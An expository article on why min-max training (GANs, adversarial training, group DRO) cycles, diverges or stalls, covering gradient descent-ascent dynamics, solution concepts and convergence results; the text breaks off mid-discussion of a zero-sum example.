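# Why min-max training of neural networks cycles, diverges or stalls

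## Min-max training and what would count as solving it

Min-max training is a family of machine-learning methods that fit a model against an adversary. Both sides act on a single loss function f(x, y). The learner chooses x, usually the weights of a neural network, to lower the loss, and the adversary chooses y to raise it:

$$\min_x \max_y f(x,y).$$

Ordinary training minimizes a loss, and gradient descent usually brings that loss down and keeps it down. In min-max training, one player minimizes an objective while another maximizes it, and gradient updates may cycle forever, diverge, or stall at a point that isn't a solution. Recognizing these failures requires a definition of a solution, and there are several conflicting definitions for neural networks.

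Most of the examples come from three applications. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network produces imitation data, such as images, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish it from real data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes the simplest version as a zero-sum game, in which the generator's loss is the negative of the discriminator's.

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as a min-max problem. For each training example, the adversary picks the perturbation that raises the loss most within a set size limit, and the learner minimizes the average of these worst-case losses.

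Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes a model's loss on whichever predefined group of data has the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), the adversary is a set of weights on the groups, and training shifts weight toward the groups with the highest loss.

### Gradient descent-ascent

The obvious algorithm is gradient descent-ascent (GDA): the learner steps down the gradient of f and the adversary steps up it. In the simultaneous version both steps start from the same point,

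$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_x \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta_y \nabla_y f(x_t, y_t).$$

In the alternating version the adversary moves after the learner and uses the new x:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta_y \nabla_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t).$$

If the adversary's choices have a limit, such as a maximum perturbation size, a projection after each ascent step returns y to the permitted set. The two step sizes need not be equal, and their quotient η_y/η_x is the timescale ratio. When steps are small, a ratio of γ amounts to roughly γ ascent steps for each descent step, as Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*

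GDA has good theoretical guarantees when f is convex-concave, meaning bowl-shaped in x for every fixed y and dome-shaped in y for every fixed x. Even then, the classical guarantees mostly cover the average of the parameters over the run, and the last iterate (the parameters at the end) can behave much worse. For example, the group DRO algorithm's guarantee for convex losses covers its average iterate, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

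With neural networks, the loss is no longer convex for the learner, and often not concave for the adversary either. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that the GAN game converges to its equilibrium if both players can update directly in the space of functions, but training updates weights, and the loss is neither convex nor concave in the weights. In group DRO, the loss is still concave for the adversary because it is linear in the group weights. The literature is inconsistent about adversarial training. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) lists it among problems with a concave adversary, whereas Mądry and colleagues treat the search for a perturbation as nonconcave, which is correct for a deep network.

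There is a useful middle ground between a concave adversary and an arbitrary one. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, applied to the adversary's problem, requires a constant μ > 0 such that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu \left( \max_{y'} f(x,y') - f(x,y) \right)$$

for all x and y. The gradient can then vanish only where the adversary has already reached its global maximum, so gradient ascent has no false summit to stop on. Concavity is not necessary for this. The function −(y² + 3 sin² y) has stretches where it curves upward, yet it satisfies the condition, and its only stationary point is the maximum at y = 0. Convergence proofs for GDA on nonconvex-nonconcave problems often assume PŁ, as Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025) note in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*.

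The condition number κ measures how hard the adversary's maximization problem is. It equals ℓ/μ, where ℓ is the smoothness constant (the gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved) and μ is the PŁ constant or, for a strongly concave adversary, the minimum curvature. When κ is large, the adversary's landscape is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A step short enough to be safe in the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones, so the adversary lags behind the learner. Even in the most benign setting, with strong convexity on one side and strong concavity on the other, the standard bound that Lin and colleagues cite for GDA grows with κ², so a tenfold larger κ raises the bound on the number of steps a hundredfold.

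### Why the order of play matters

In a convex-concave game on closed, bounded, convex sets, min-max and max-min have the same value, so it makes no difference who commits first. The order can matter in other games, such as f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Whatever x the learner commits to, the adversary can choose y so that the sum is π/2 and the loss is 1, so the min-max value is 1. If the adversary commits first, the learner can bring the sum to −π/2, so the max-min value is −1.

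The worst-case loss is the function

$$\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y),$$

the loss at a given x once the adversary has done its utmost. It is what worst-case training tries to lower. For sin(x + y) it equals 1 everywhere, and the learner has nothing to choose between.

A Nash point is a pair (x*, y*) at which neither player can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays put:

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

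Jin and colleagues use the function sin(x + y) to prove that such points need not exist. Both partial derivatives are cos(x + y) and must be zero at any candidate point, so the sine there is 1 or −1. Where it is 1, the learner can lower the loss by moving either way, and where it is −1, the adversary can raise the loss by doing the same. Small moves are enough in both cases, so the function also has no local Nash point, where the inequalities need to hold only for small changes.

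Without a Nash point, the problem has no solution as a game in which both sides choose at once, without seeing the other's choice, and neither may randomize. Jin and colleagues argue that GANs and adversarial training are instead sequential games. A classifier, for example, is fixed before an attacker studies it. The right target for such a game is a global minimax point, where x* minimizes Φ and y* is a best response to x*, that is, a global maximum of f(x*, ·). By this standard sin(x + y) has infinitely many solutions, since any x works when paired with a y that makes x + y equal π/2.

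### Local solutions

Gradient methods see only the neighborhood of the current point, so the theory needs a local version of the sequential solution. Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point. At such a point y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·), and x* is a local minimum of the loss after the adversary has re-optimized nearby. More exactly, for every small enough radius ε, x* must be a local minimum of

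$$g_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|y-y^*\|\le\varepsilon} f(x,y).$$

A local minimax point differs from a local Nash point in that the adversary may respond when the learner moves, instead of staying fixed.

A quadratic example makes the gap visible. Let

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 4xy - y^2.$$

For fixed x, the derivative in y is 4x − 2y, so the adversary's best reply is y = 2x. Substituting it gives Φ(x) = −x² + 8x² − 4x² = 3x², which has its minimum at x = 0. The origin is therefore both a local and a global minimax point. But if y stays at 0, the loss is −x², which the learner can lower by moving x in either direction, so the origin is not a local Nash point.

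If the learner moves from 0 to 0.1 and the adversary stays at 0, the loss drops to −0.01. If the adversary then responds with y = 0.2, the loss rises to 0.03, and the learner would have done better to stay at 0. Even a much smaller response cancels the learner's gain, since the loss turns positive at about y = 0.027 as y increases toward 0.2. The origin is the correct solution for a learner facing an adversary that reacts, but whether GDA settles there depends on the timescale ratio.

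Second derivatives provide a test for both concepts at a point where the gradients vanish. Write f_xx, f_xy, f_yx and f_yy for the blocks of second derivatives. A sufficient condition for a local Nash point is that f_yy is negative definite (downward curvature in every direction of y) and f_xx positive definite. For a local minimax point the requirement on f_yy is the same, but the matrix that must be positive definite is

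$$f_{xx} - f_{xy}\, f_{yy}^{-1}\, f_{yx}.$$

The added term is the effect of the adversary's reply. In the quadratic example, f_xx is −2 and the reply adds 8, for a total of 6, the curvature of 3x². Because f_yy is negative definite, the reply can only add curvature. This fits the general result that every local Nash point is also a local minimax point.

The weakest criterion is stationarity, which requires only that both players' gradients be zero. If f is differentiable, every local minimax point in the interior of the permitted region is stationary, but many stationary points are not solutions. The function y² − x² is stationary at the origin, where each player has its worst choice and would gain by any move. An algorithm whose gradients have shrunk to zero may have stopped at such a point.

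A global minimax point need not be a stationary point, unlike a global minimum in ordinary smooth minimization. A continuous f always has a global minimax point on closed and bounded sets. Jin and colleagues give the example 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π, whose global minimax points lie at x = 0 with y = π or y = −π. The derivative in x at those points is 0.2y, about 0.63 in size, so GDA would move away from them. Local minimax points may not exist at all. Neither problem arises when all the adversary's local maxima are global and f is strongly concave in y around them, because the global minimax point is then also a local one.

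### The gradient of the worst-case loss

If Φ is the target, the learner needs its gradient, and Φ contains a maximization that shifts whenever x does. Danskin's theorem shows when this complication drops out. Suppose that the adversary chooses from a nonempty compact set, that f is differentiable in x for every y, and that the gradient in x is continuous in x and y jointly. If the maximizer y*(x) is unique, then Φ is differentiable at x and

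$$\nabla \Phi(x) = \nabla_x f(x, y^*(x)).$$

The learner can find the worst y, treat it as a constant and differentiate with respect to x. In the quadratic example, with y confined to some wide interval, the derivative in x is −2x + 4y. At y = 2x it equals 6x, which is the derivative of 3x².

The theorem requires an exact maximizer. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows how training can fail without one, using a single-neuron network. Its loss is the square of max(wz, 0), where w is the weight and z, between −1 and 1, is the adversary's input. At w = 1, the worst input is z = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to w is 2. The input z = 0 is also a stationary point for the adversary. If the attack stops there, the gradient with respect to w is zero and training stalls, although the worst-case loss is still 1.

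It matters just as much that the maximizer is unique. With several maximizers, Danskin's theorem gives the slope of Φ in any direction h as the largest value of h·∇ₓf over all of them. In the earlier example, 0.2xy − cos y, the replies π and −π are equally damaging at x = 0, so Φ has a kink there and rises on both sides at a rate of about 0.63. If training picks y = π, the gradient sends x in the negative direction, the reply −π becomes the stronger one, and Φ goes up. Mądry and colleagues had drawn from the theorem the corollary that a nonzero gradient at any exact maximizer gives a direction of descent. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted this with a counterexample.

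Kinks also complicate the question of when to stop. For a function like |x| the slope has size 1 everywhere except at the exact minimum, so a small gradient is useless as a sign of being close. Lin and colleagues therefore smooth Φ first, replacing it with its Moreau envelope,

$$\Phi_\lambda(x) = \min_w \left\{ \Phi(w) + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|w-x\|^2 \right\},$$

and ask for a small gradient of that. A point that passes is close to another point where Φ itself is nearly flat. Their reason for judging x through Φ, and not the pair (x, y) through the gradients of f, is practical: people who train a robust classifier want the classifier and have no use for the adversarial noise. The matter is not settled, and Peng and colleagues still describe a proper definition of stationarity for nonconvex-nonconcave problems as a fundamental challenge.

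### Exploitability and the training curve

In practice nobody can verify that a large network sits at a local minimax point, and the more useful question is what a new opponent could do to it. Exploitability is how much a freshly optimized opponent can gain against a trained player. For a learner that ends training at x, opposite an adversary at y, it is

$$\Phi(x) - f(x,y).$$

To estimate it, one freezes x, optimizes an adversary from scratch and compares the resulting loss with f(x, y). The corresponding figure for the adversary is f(x, y) minus the lowest loss that a new learner could reach against y. Both figures are zero if and only if (x, y) is a Nash point. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines approximate equilibria by limiting how much any player can gain by deviating.

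For sin(x + y) the two figures add up to 2 at every point, so requiring both to be zero would rule out every outcome. In worst-case training the learner's figure matters more, but it can be zero even at a poor x if the adversary has already maximized the loss, so a second measure is needed. The group DRO paper measures the excess worst-case loss, which is Φ(x) minus the smallest attainable Φ. With a handful of groups, Φ is easy to compute by evaluating each group and taking the highest loss. A neural adversary's options can't be enumerated this way. The new opponent gives only a lower bound on the exploitability, since an attack may fail only because the attacker is weak.

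Training software usually plots f(x_t, y_t), the loss of the current learner against the current adversary. This curve can be flat even when nothing has converged. For example, when simultaneous GDA runs on sin(x + y) with equal step sizes from x = y = 0, the two gradients are equal, so x falls by exactly as much as y rises and the loss stays at zero. After a thousand steps of size 0.01, x is −10 and y is 10, and both are still moving as fast as they were at the start. A new adversary could raise the loss to 1 at any step. The single neuron also produces a flat curve, but there it is flat because neither side moves.

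A falling loss curve is open to a similar doubt, because the learner may have improved only against the attack it trains on. Mądry and colleagues took the steady decline of the adversarial loss during training as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem, but they also had better evidence. Their adversary used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within the perturbation limit. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses were close together. That makes a much stronger gradient attack unlikely, though they conceded that isolated, higher maxima might exist. They also ran new attacks on the trained networks. On MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% against a 40-step attack like the one in training, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

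On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, a network that they trained against a one-step attack classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack, better than its 90.3% on unaltered images. But its accuracy against a seven-step PGD attack was 0.0%.

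## Why simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward

GDA fails even on f(x, y) = xy, where x and y can be any real numbers. The origin is the only Nash point, because the learner can always lower the loss when y is not zero, and the adversary can always raise it when x is not zero. The function is linear in each variable and therefore convex-concave, so nonconvexity can't explain the failure. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives essentially this loss from a GAN with a linear generator and discriminator.

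With infinitely small steps, GDA becomes a continuous flow:

$$\dot x = -y, \qquad \dot y = x.$$

The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so every trajectory is a circle. When both variables are positive, the learner lowers x. Once x is negative, the adversary gains by lowering y, and once y is negative too, the learner gains by raising x again. When x becomes positive, the adversary raises y, and the cycle repeats.

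A simultaneous step of size η takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The cross terms cancel in the new squared distance:

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1+η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps and about 145 times in 1,000. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains that the flow follows a circle, but a finite step follows the tangent and so ends outside it. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but any positive step size still increases the distance. One full turn increases it by about 37% at η = 0.1 and by about 3% at η = 0.01.

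In the alternating version the adversary uses the learner's new position, and the update becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ y_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\eta \\ \eta & 1-\eta^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ y_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is 1 − η² + η² = 1, so the update preserves area. It also preserves x² + y² − ηxy, a version of the conserved energy that Bailey and colleagues identify. For η below 2, the iterates therefore stay on an ellipse around the origin, so they remain bounded but don't converge. At η = 0.1, the ellipse is only about 5% longer than it is wide.

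### Curvature, rotation and the step-size limit

Not every convex-concave function behaves this way. Seung (2019), in *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation*, compares xy with (x² − y²)/2, which is the same surface rotated by 45 degrees. On the second function the flow goes straight to the origin. The difference lies in which directions each player controls, and the Jacobian of the joint gradient field captures it:

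$$v = \begin{pmatrix} -\nabla_x f \\ \nabla_y f \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} -f_{xx} & 0 \\ 0 & f_{yy} \end{pmatrix}}_{S} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f_{xy} \\ f_{yx} & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{A}.$$

The symmetric part S of J contains each player's own curvature, and the antisymmetric part A contains the coupling between them. Near a stationary point, a small displacement d changes at the rate Jd. Half its squared length changes at the rate dᵀSd, which doesn't depend on A because dᵀAd is always zero. So S moves the players toward or away from the point, while A rotates them around it. Seung compares S to friction and A to the magnetic force on a charged particle, which acts at right angles to the motion. The function (x² − y²)/2 produces only friction, and xy only rotation.

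To find out whether GDA converges near a stationary point, one needs the eigenvalues of J. A simultaneous step multiplies a small displacement by I + ηJ, so each eigenvalue λ of J becomes a factor 1 + ηλ, and the displacement dies out if all these factors have absolute value below 1. For λ = −a + bi,

$$|1+\eta\lambda|^2 = 1 - 2\eta a + \eta^2(a^2+b^2).$$

This is below 1 only if a is positive and

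$$\eta < \frac{2a}{a^2+b^2} = \frac{-2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

For xy, the eigenvalues are ±i. Their real part is zero, so no step size makes simultaneous GDA converge. The same is true at the origin of −x² + 4xy − y², the earlier example of a local minimax point that isn't a local Nash point. The eigenvalues there are about ±3.46i, with zero real part because the learner's curvature pushes outward exactly as hard as the adversary's pulls inward. With equal step sizes for both players, simultaneous GDA spirals away from the correct solution.

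Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, used this condition to explain why GANs are harder to train than ordinary networks. In ordinary minimization J is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the limit on the step size is 2/|λ|. Rotation gives the eigenvalues an imaginary part, and when b is much larger than a, the limit shrinks with the square of b/a.

The loss x²/2 + bxy − y²/2 shows how quickly the step size must shrink as the coupling b grows. The loss is strongly convex for the learner and strongly concave for the adversary, and its gradient dynamics have eigenvalues −1 ± bi. Without coupling, any step size below 2 works. The limit falls to about 0.02 at b = 10 and 0.0002 at b = 100. Even with the best constant step size, reducing the distance to the equilibrium tenfold takes about 460 steps at b = 10 and 46,000 at b = 100. The condition number κ is roughly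 b, so the number of steps grows with κ², in line with the standard bound that Lin and colleagues cite.

Damping on one player can be enough for convergence. If the loss is xy − 0.05y², only the adversary, y, has curvature of its own, but both eigenvalues of the Jacobian have real part −0.05, and simultaneous GDA converges for any step size below 0.1. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyzes GANs through Jacobians of this kind, in which one player's block is zero and all the damping comes from the other player.

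Mescheder and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues for a small GAN trained to reproduce eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 units. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues lay very close to the imaginary axis, where rotation dominates. With simultaneous updates, the GAN's output jumped from cluster to cluster for 20,000 steps without settling, whereas consensus optimization, which also penalizes the size of the gradients, converged. This is direct evidence of the mechanism, though in networks far smaller than those used in practice. The eigenvalue test also covers only behavior near the stationary point, so it can't rule out cycles farther away, which persist in many nonlinear games.

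### What finite steps add to the flow

The flow on xy neither converges nor diverges, so the outward motion must come from the finite steps. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, calculated this contribution for general games by looking for a modified flow that follows the discrete updates more closely than the original one does. Over a time η, a trajectory of the original flow moves by ηv + (η²/2)Jv, up to smaller terms. A simultaneous GDA step moves by ηv alone. The modified flow therefore needs a correction that cancels the second-order term:

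$$\dot z = v - \tfrac{\eta}{2} J v, \qquad z = (x,y).$$

For xy the correction is (η/2)(x, y), which points directly away from the origin. In a general min-max problem, the correction amounts to changing what the learner minimizes to

$$f + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 - \tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_y f\|^2,$$

with a matching change for the adversary. Each player now also reduces its own gradient, which has a calming effect, and increases its opponent's, which can destabilize training. Ordinary gradient descent has only the first effect.

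Alternating updates change the drift of the player that moves second. On the objective xy with equal step sizes, the first player still drifts outward, but the second drifts inward. The two effects cancel over a full rotation.

This drift can turn a stable point into an unstable one. For the loss 0.045x² + xy − 0.045y², the gradient flow has eigenvalues −0.09 ± i, so it spirals inward. Simultaneous GDA also converges for step sizes below about 0.179, but at 0.2 it spirals outward, while alternating GDA still converges. Rosca and colleagues demonstrate this difference on a closely related game with the same coefficient and step size.

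They then trained GANs with millions of parameters on CIFAR10 using plain stochastic gradient descent, and measured image quality with the standard Inception Score. With the zero-sum loss, simultaneous updates did substantially worse than alternating ones. Runge-Kutta integration, which tracks the original flow much more accurately, also beat simultaneous updates. With added penalties that cancel the harmful part of the drift, simultaneous training matched the peak score of Adam, an adaptive optimizer, although it needed more iterations and its results varied more between random seeds.

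These results make drift a plausible cause of poor GAN training, though not in every case. The choice between simultaneous and alternating updates made little difference when Rosca and colleagues switched to the non-saturating loss, a common variant that gives the generator a separate objective, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The analysis also assumes steps small enough that higher-order errors are negligible. Removing the drift from xy would still not lead to the solution, because the original game's own dynamics move in circles.

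### Averaging the iterates

An orbit around a solution has its center near that solution, which suggests returning the average of the iterates instead of the last one. In convex-concave games there is a proof that this works. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over T steps. Convexity in x and concavity in y imply, for every fixed x and y,

$$f(\bar x, y) - f(x, \bar y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(x_t,y) - f(x,y_t)\big].$$

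At the worst x and y, the left side is the sum of the averaged pair's two exploitability figures, and the right side is the sum of the players' average regrets. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by making the best single choice throughout. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the averaged pair approaches a Nash point, even if the iterates keep cycling.

On xy the calculation is even simpler. Each adversary step adds η times the learner's position to y, so the average of x over T steps is exactly

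$$\bar x = \frac{y_T - y_0}{\eta T}.$$

With alternating updates, y stays bounded, so the average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With simultaneous updates, y_T grows exponentially, faster than the T in the denominator, so the average diverges too, as Gidel and colleagues prove.

If the players must stay within bounded convex sets, the averaged iterates converge for both simultaneous and alternating GDA. The known rate for simultaneous GDA is 1/√T. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves a rate of 1/T for alternating GDA with a small constant step size, in games where each player's equilibrium strategy gives every action a positive probability. According to the paper, this is the first proof that alternation improves GDA in the constrained setting. The faster rate applies to the average, and the last iterate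 may still circle.

The inequality above fails for neural networks because it relies on convexity. Suppose a cycle visits two networks that are identical except that two hidden units have swapped places. Both compute the same function. Averaging their weights makes these two units identical, and the resulting network may perform much worse than either original.

Averaging nevertheless often helps GANs. In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) averaged the generator's weights outside the training loop, so the average did not affect training. They compared a uniform average with an exponential one, in which older weights count for progressively less. Both improved image quality across several datasets and architectures, but uniform averages over long periods could hurt, and in their main experiments they started the uniform average only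 after 100,000 iterations. The exponential average was more robust, probably because it mixes mostly recent networks, which resemble each other more than networks from distant parts of the run do.

Even on xy, an exponential average doesn't converge. Yazıcı and colleagues calculated that for the continuous flow on a circle of radius 1, a discount factor of 0.999 per unit of time reduces the oscillation to a radius of about 0.001. A factor closer to 1 shrinks the oscillation further but never eliminates it.

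### Negative step sizes

Extragradient methods, which evaluate the gradient at a look-ahead point, make the last iterate converge on xy, but they change the algorithm. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, asked whether a different choice of step sizes could be enough. If the learner uses step size α and the adversary β, one simultaneous update on xy has the matrix

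$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\alpha \\ \beta & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is 1 + αβ. If both step sizes are nonnegative, the determinant is at least 1 at every step. A patch of starting points then never loses area, so it can't shrink to the origin, however the step sizes vary over time. The same argument covers equal step sizes of either sign, since 1 + α² is also at least 1. Constant step sizes fail because the matrix always has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more. Shugart and Altschuler extend all three results to every bilinear game with a nonzero coupling matrix. Decaying step sizes, alternating updates and a faster adversary all fall within the nonnegative case, so none of them can make GDA converge on such a game.

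A working schedule must therefore vary over time, treat the players differently and sometimes use a negative step size, which moves a player against its own interest. Their schedule for bilinear games works in pairs of steps. In the first, the learner uses h and the adversary −h, and in the second they swap signs. The product of the two matrices, with the later step on the left, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & h \\ h & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -h \\ -h & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-h^2 & -h+h \\ h-h & -h^2+1 \end{pmatrix} = (1-h^2)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

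The first-order terms cancel, and the remaining terms pull the point toward the origin. From (1, 0) with h = 0.5, the first step leads to (1, −0.5), slightly farther from the origin, and the second to (0.75, 0). With h = 0.1, 100 steps multiply the distance from the origin by about 0.61, whereas ordinary simultaneous GDA multiplies it by 1.64. On a bilinear game, each pair of steps is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on half the squared length of the gradient, which both players reduce together.

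This exact cancellation depends on the gradient being linear, and the schedule can fail when it is not. For general smooth convex-concave losses, Shugart and Altschuler use a different schedule, in which a randomly chosen player takes the negative step. Their guarantee for these losses covers the best iterate, the one with the smallest gradient during the run, while their guarantee for bilinear and quadratic problems covers the last iterate. They prove results only for convex-concave problems, and for other problems they only remark that local convergence, without a rate, follows if the steps are arbitrarily small.

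## Cycles and false solutions in nonlinear games

The flow on xy circles the solution at a fixed distance, and details of the algorithm determine whether training drifts inward or outward. Losses that are nonlinear in both players' parameters allow more outcomes. A trajectory may keep returning close to its starting point, as on xy. It may instead approach a cycle that attracts all nearby trajectories and contains no stationary point, or converge to a stationary point that isn't a solution.

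### Bilinear games under a nonlinear parameterization

A GAN's two networks compete through their outputs, but training changes their weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied a class of games with this indirect competition. Each player passes its parameters through a smooth function of its own, F or G, and the outputs meet in a bilinear game with payoff matrix U:

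$$f(x,y) = F(x)^{\top} U\, G(y).$$

They call these hidden bilinear games. In the smallest case each player has two actions, and its function outputs the probability of the first one, a(x) for the learner and b(y) for the adversary. Suppose that the matrix game has a unique equilibrium, with probabilities a* and b* strictly between 0 and 1. Up to a constant, the loss is then v(a(x) − a*)(b(y) − b*) for some nonzero number v, and the GDA flow is

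$$\dot x = -v\,(b(y)-b^*)\,\nabla a(x), \qquad \dot y = v\,(a(x)-a^*)\,\nabla b(y).$$

However many weights the learner has, its velocity is always parallel to ∇a(x). It can only move back and forth along a single curve, the one that gradient ascent on a would trace. Since a increases strictly along that curve, its value identifies x, and the two numbers a and b describe the whole state. Flokas and colleagues proved that the flow conserves

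$$H = \int_{a^*}^{a} \frac{s-a^*}{\|\nabla a\|^2}\,ds + \int_{b^*}^{b} \frac{s-b^*}{\|\nabla b\|^2}\,ds,$$

with each gradient taken at the point of the curve where the output equals s. The first integral changes at the rate −v(a − a*)(b − b*) and the second at exactly the opposite rate. H is zero only at the equilibrium, so a trajectory that starts elsewhere never gets there. Every trajectory is in fact periodic, provided that neither output function has a zero gradient at the start and that a* and b* are attainable along the two curves.

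For example, in matching pennies, the equilibrium is a* = b* = 1/2. Let a = σ(x) and b = σ(y), where σ is the logistic function and x and y are single weights. The loss is (σ(x) − ½)(σ(y) − ½), and for v = 1 the conserved quantity H is cosh x + cosh y − 2. From x = 2 and y = 0, the learner's probability swings between 0.88 and 0.12 forever. With logistic outputs, finite simultaneous steps never decrease H, so discretization again does not bring the players to the equilibrium.

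With more than two actions, the orbits may not close. If each output is a logistic function with its own separate parameters, almost every trajectory still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, holds because the flow preserves volume after a change of variables and the conserved quantity keeps its trajectories bounded. Real networks share weights between outputs, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

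In the two-action case, the time averages of a and b converge to a* and b*. Averaging outputs rather than weights avoids the problem of averaging two networks whose hidden units have swapped places. To use this average, one would save networks from across the run and pick one at random each time an output is needed.

### Cycles that attract

Recurrence depends on an exact balance, which a small change to the loss can upset. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, give the example

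$$f(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right)$$

for a small positive ε. The flow is ẋ = −y, ẏ = x + ε(y − y³), and half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate εy²(1 − y²). The distance grows while |y| is below 1 and shrinks while it is above. On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the gains and losses cancel at r² = 4/3. Trajectories from inside and outside therefore approach a cycle of radius about 1.15.

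The origin is the only stationary point, but it isn't a solution, because y = 0 is a local minimum for the maximizing player. The worst-case loss has a minimum at x = 0, where the maximizing player's best replies are y = 1 and y = −1. But the derivative in x there equals y, which is 1 or −1, so GDA would leave at once, as in the earlier example 0.2xy − cos y. At ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.0025 at this minimum but rises to about 4.3 at the cycle's largest x.

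Hsieh and colleagues proved that many algorithms can't avoid such a trap. The theorem covers stochastic GDA, the proximal point method, extragradient, the optimistic method (which replaces the look-ahead gradient with a stored one) and a method that estimates gradients from loss values alone. For the gradient-based methods it also covers alternating updates, moving averages and several adversary steps per learner step. The gradient noise must have zero mean and bounded variance, and the step sizes must satisfy

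$$\frac{A}{n} \;\le\; \gamma_n \;\le\; \frac{B}{\sqrt{n(\log n)^{1+\delta}}}$$

for some positive constants A, B and δ. Steps proportional to 1/n qualify. The gradient-free method has a similar condition that also involves its sampling radius. If training starts in a certain neighborhood of the attractor, and the steps are small enough, it converges to the attractor with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

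Extragradient converges on xy but can still be drawn into an attracting cycle in other games. An extragradient step of size γ differs from a GDA step by a correction of order γ². On xy, this correction is enough to make the method converge because the flow itself moves neither toward the solution nor away from it. Near an attracting cycle, the flow pulls trajectories toward the cycle at a rate proportional to γ, and when γ is small the correction is too weak to counteract that pull.

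The theorem does not cover constant step sizes or Adam. Hsieh and colleagues tested these and several second-order methods only in simulation, and found similar failures on their two-variable examples. They leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training, including GAN training.

### No algorithm converges in every game

A better algorithm can't remove the problem in general. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two weak requirements. It may stop only at stationary points, and with suitable settings, such as a small step size, it must avoid strict maxima from almost every starting point. A strict maximum is a stationary point where the Jacobian of the gradient flow, in which each player descends its own loss, has a positive definite symmetric part. Each player is then at a local maximum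 of its own loss, and from any nearby position the flow moves away from the point.

Letcher then constructed a two-player game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. The players' private losses are x⁶/6 − x²/2 and y⁶/6 − y²/2, and the first player also pays the second

$$xy + \frac{y^4+y^6-x^4-x^6}{4\,(1+x^2)(1+y^2)}.$$

Both total losses go to infinity as the parameters do. For a single smooth loss, this would guarantee that a global minimum exists, and gradient descent with a small enough step would converge to a stationary point under mild conditions. In the game, any algorithm must send both losses to infinity, converge to the strict maximum, stop at a nonstationary point or cycle. A reasonable algorithm avoids the strict maximum and nonstationary points, so it can only diverge or cycle. Adding a strict minimum doesn't help, because its region of attraction can be so small that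 a random start misses it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Because of the private losses, this game isn't zero-sum. For the zero-sum case Letcher has a narrower theorem, about the loss

$$f(x,y) = xy - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4.$$

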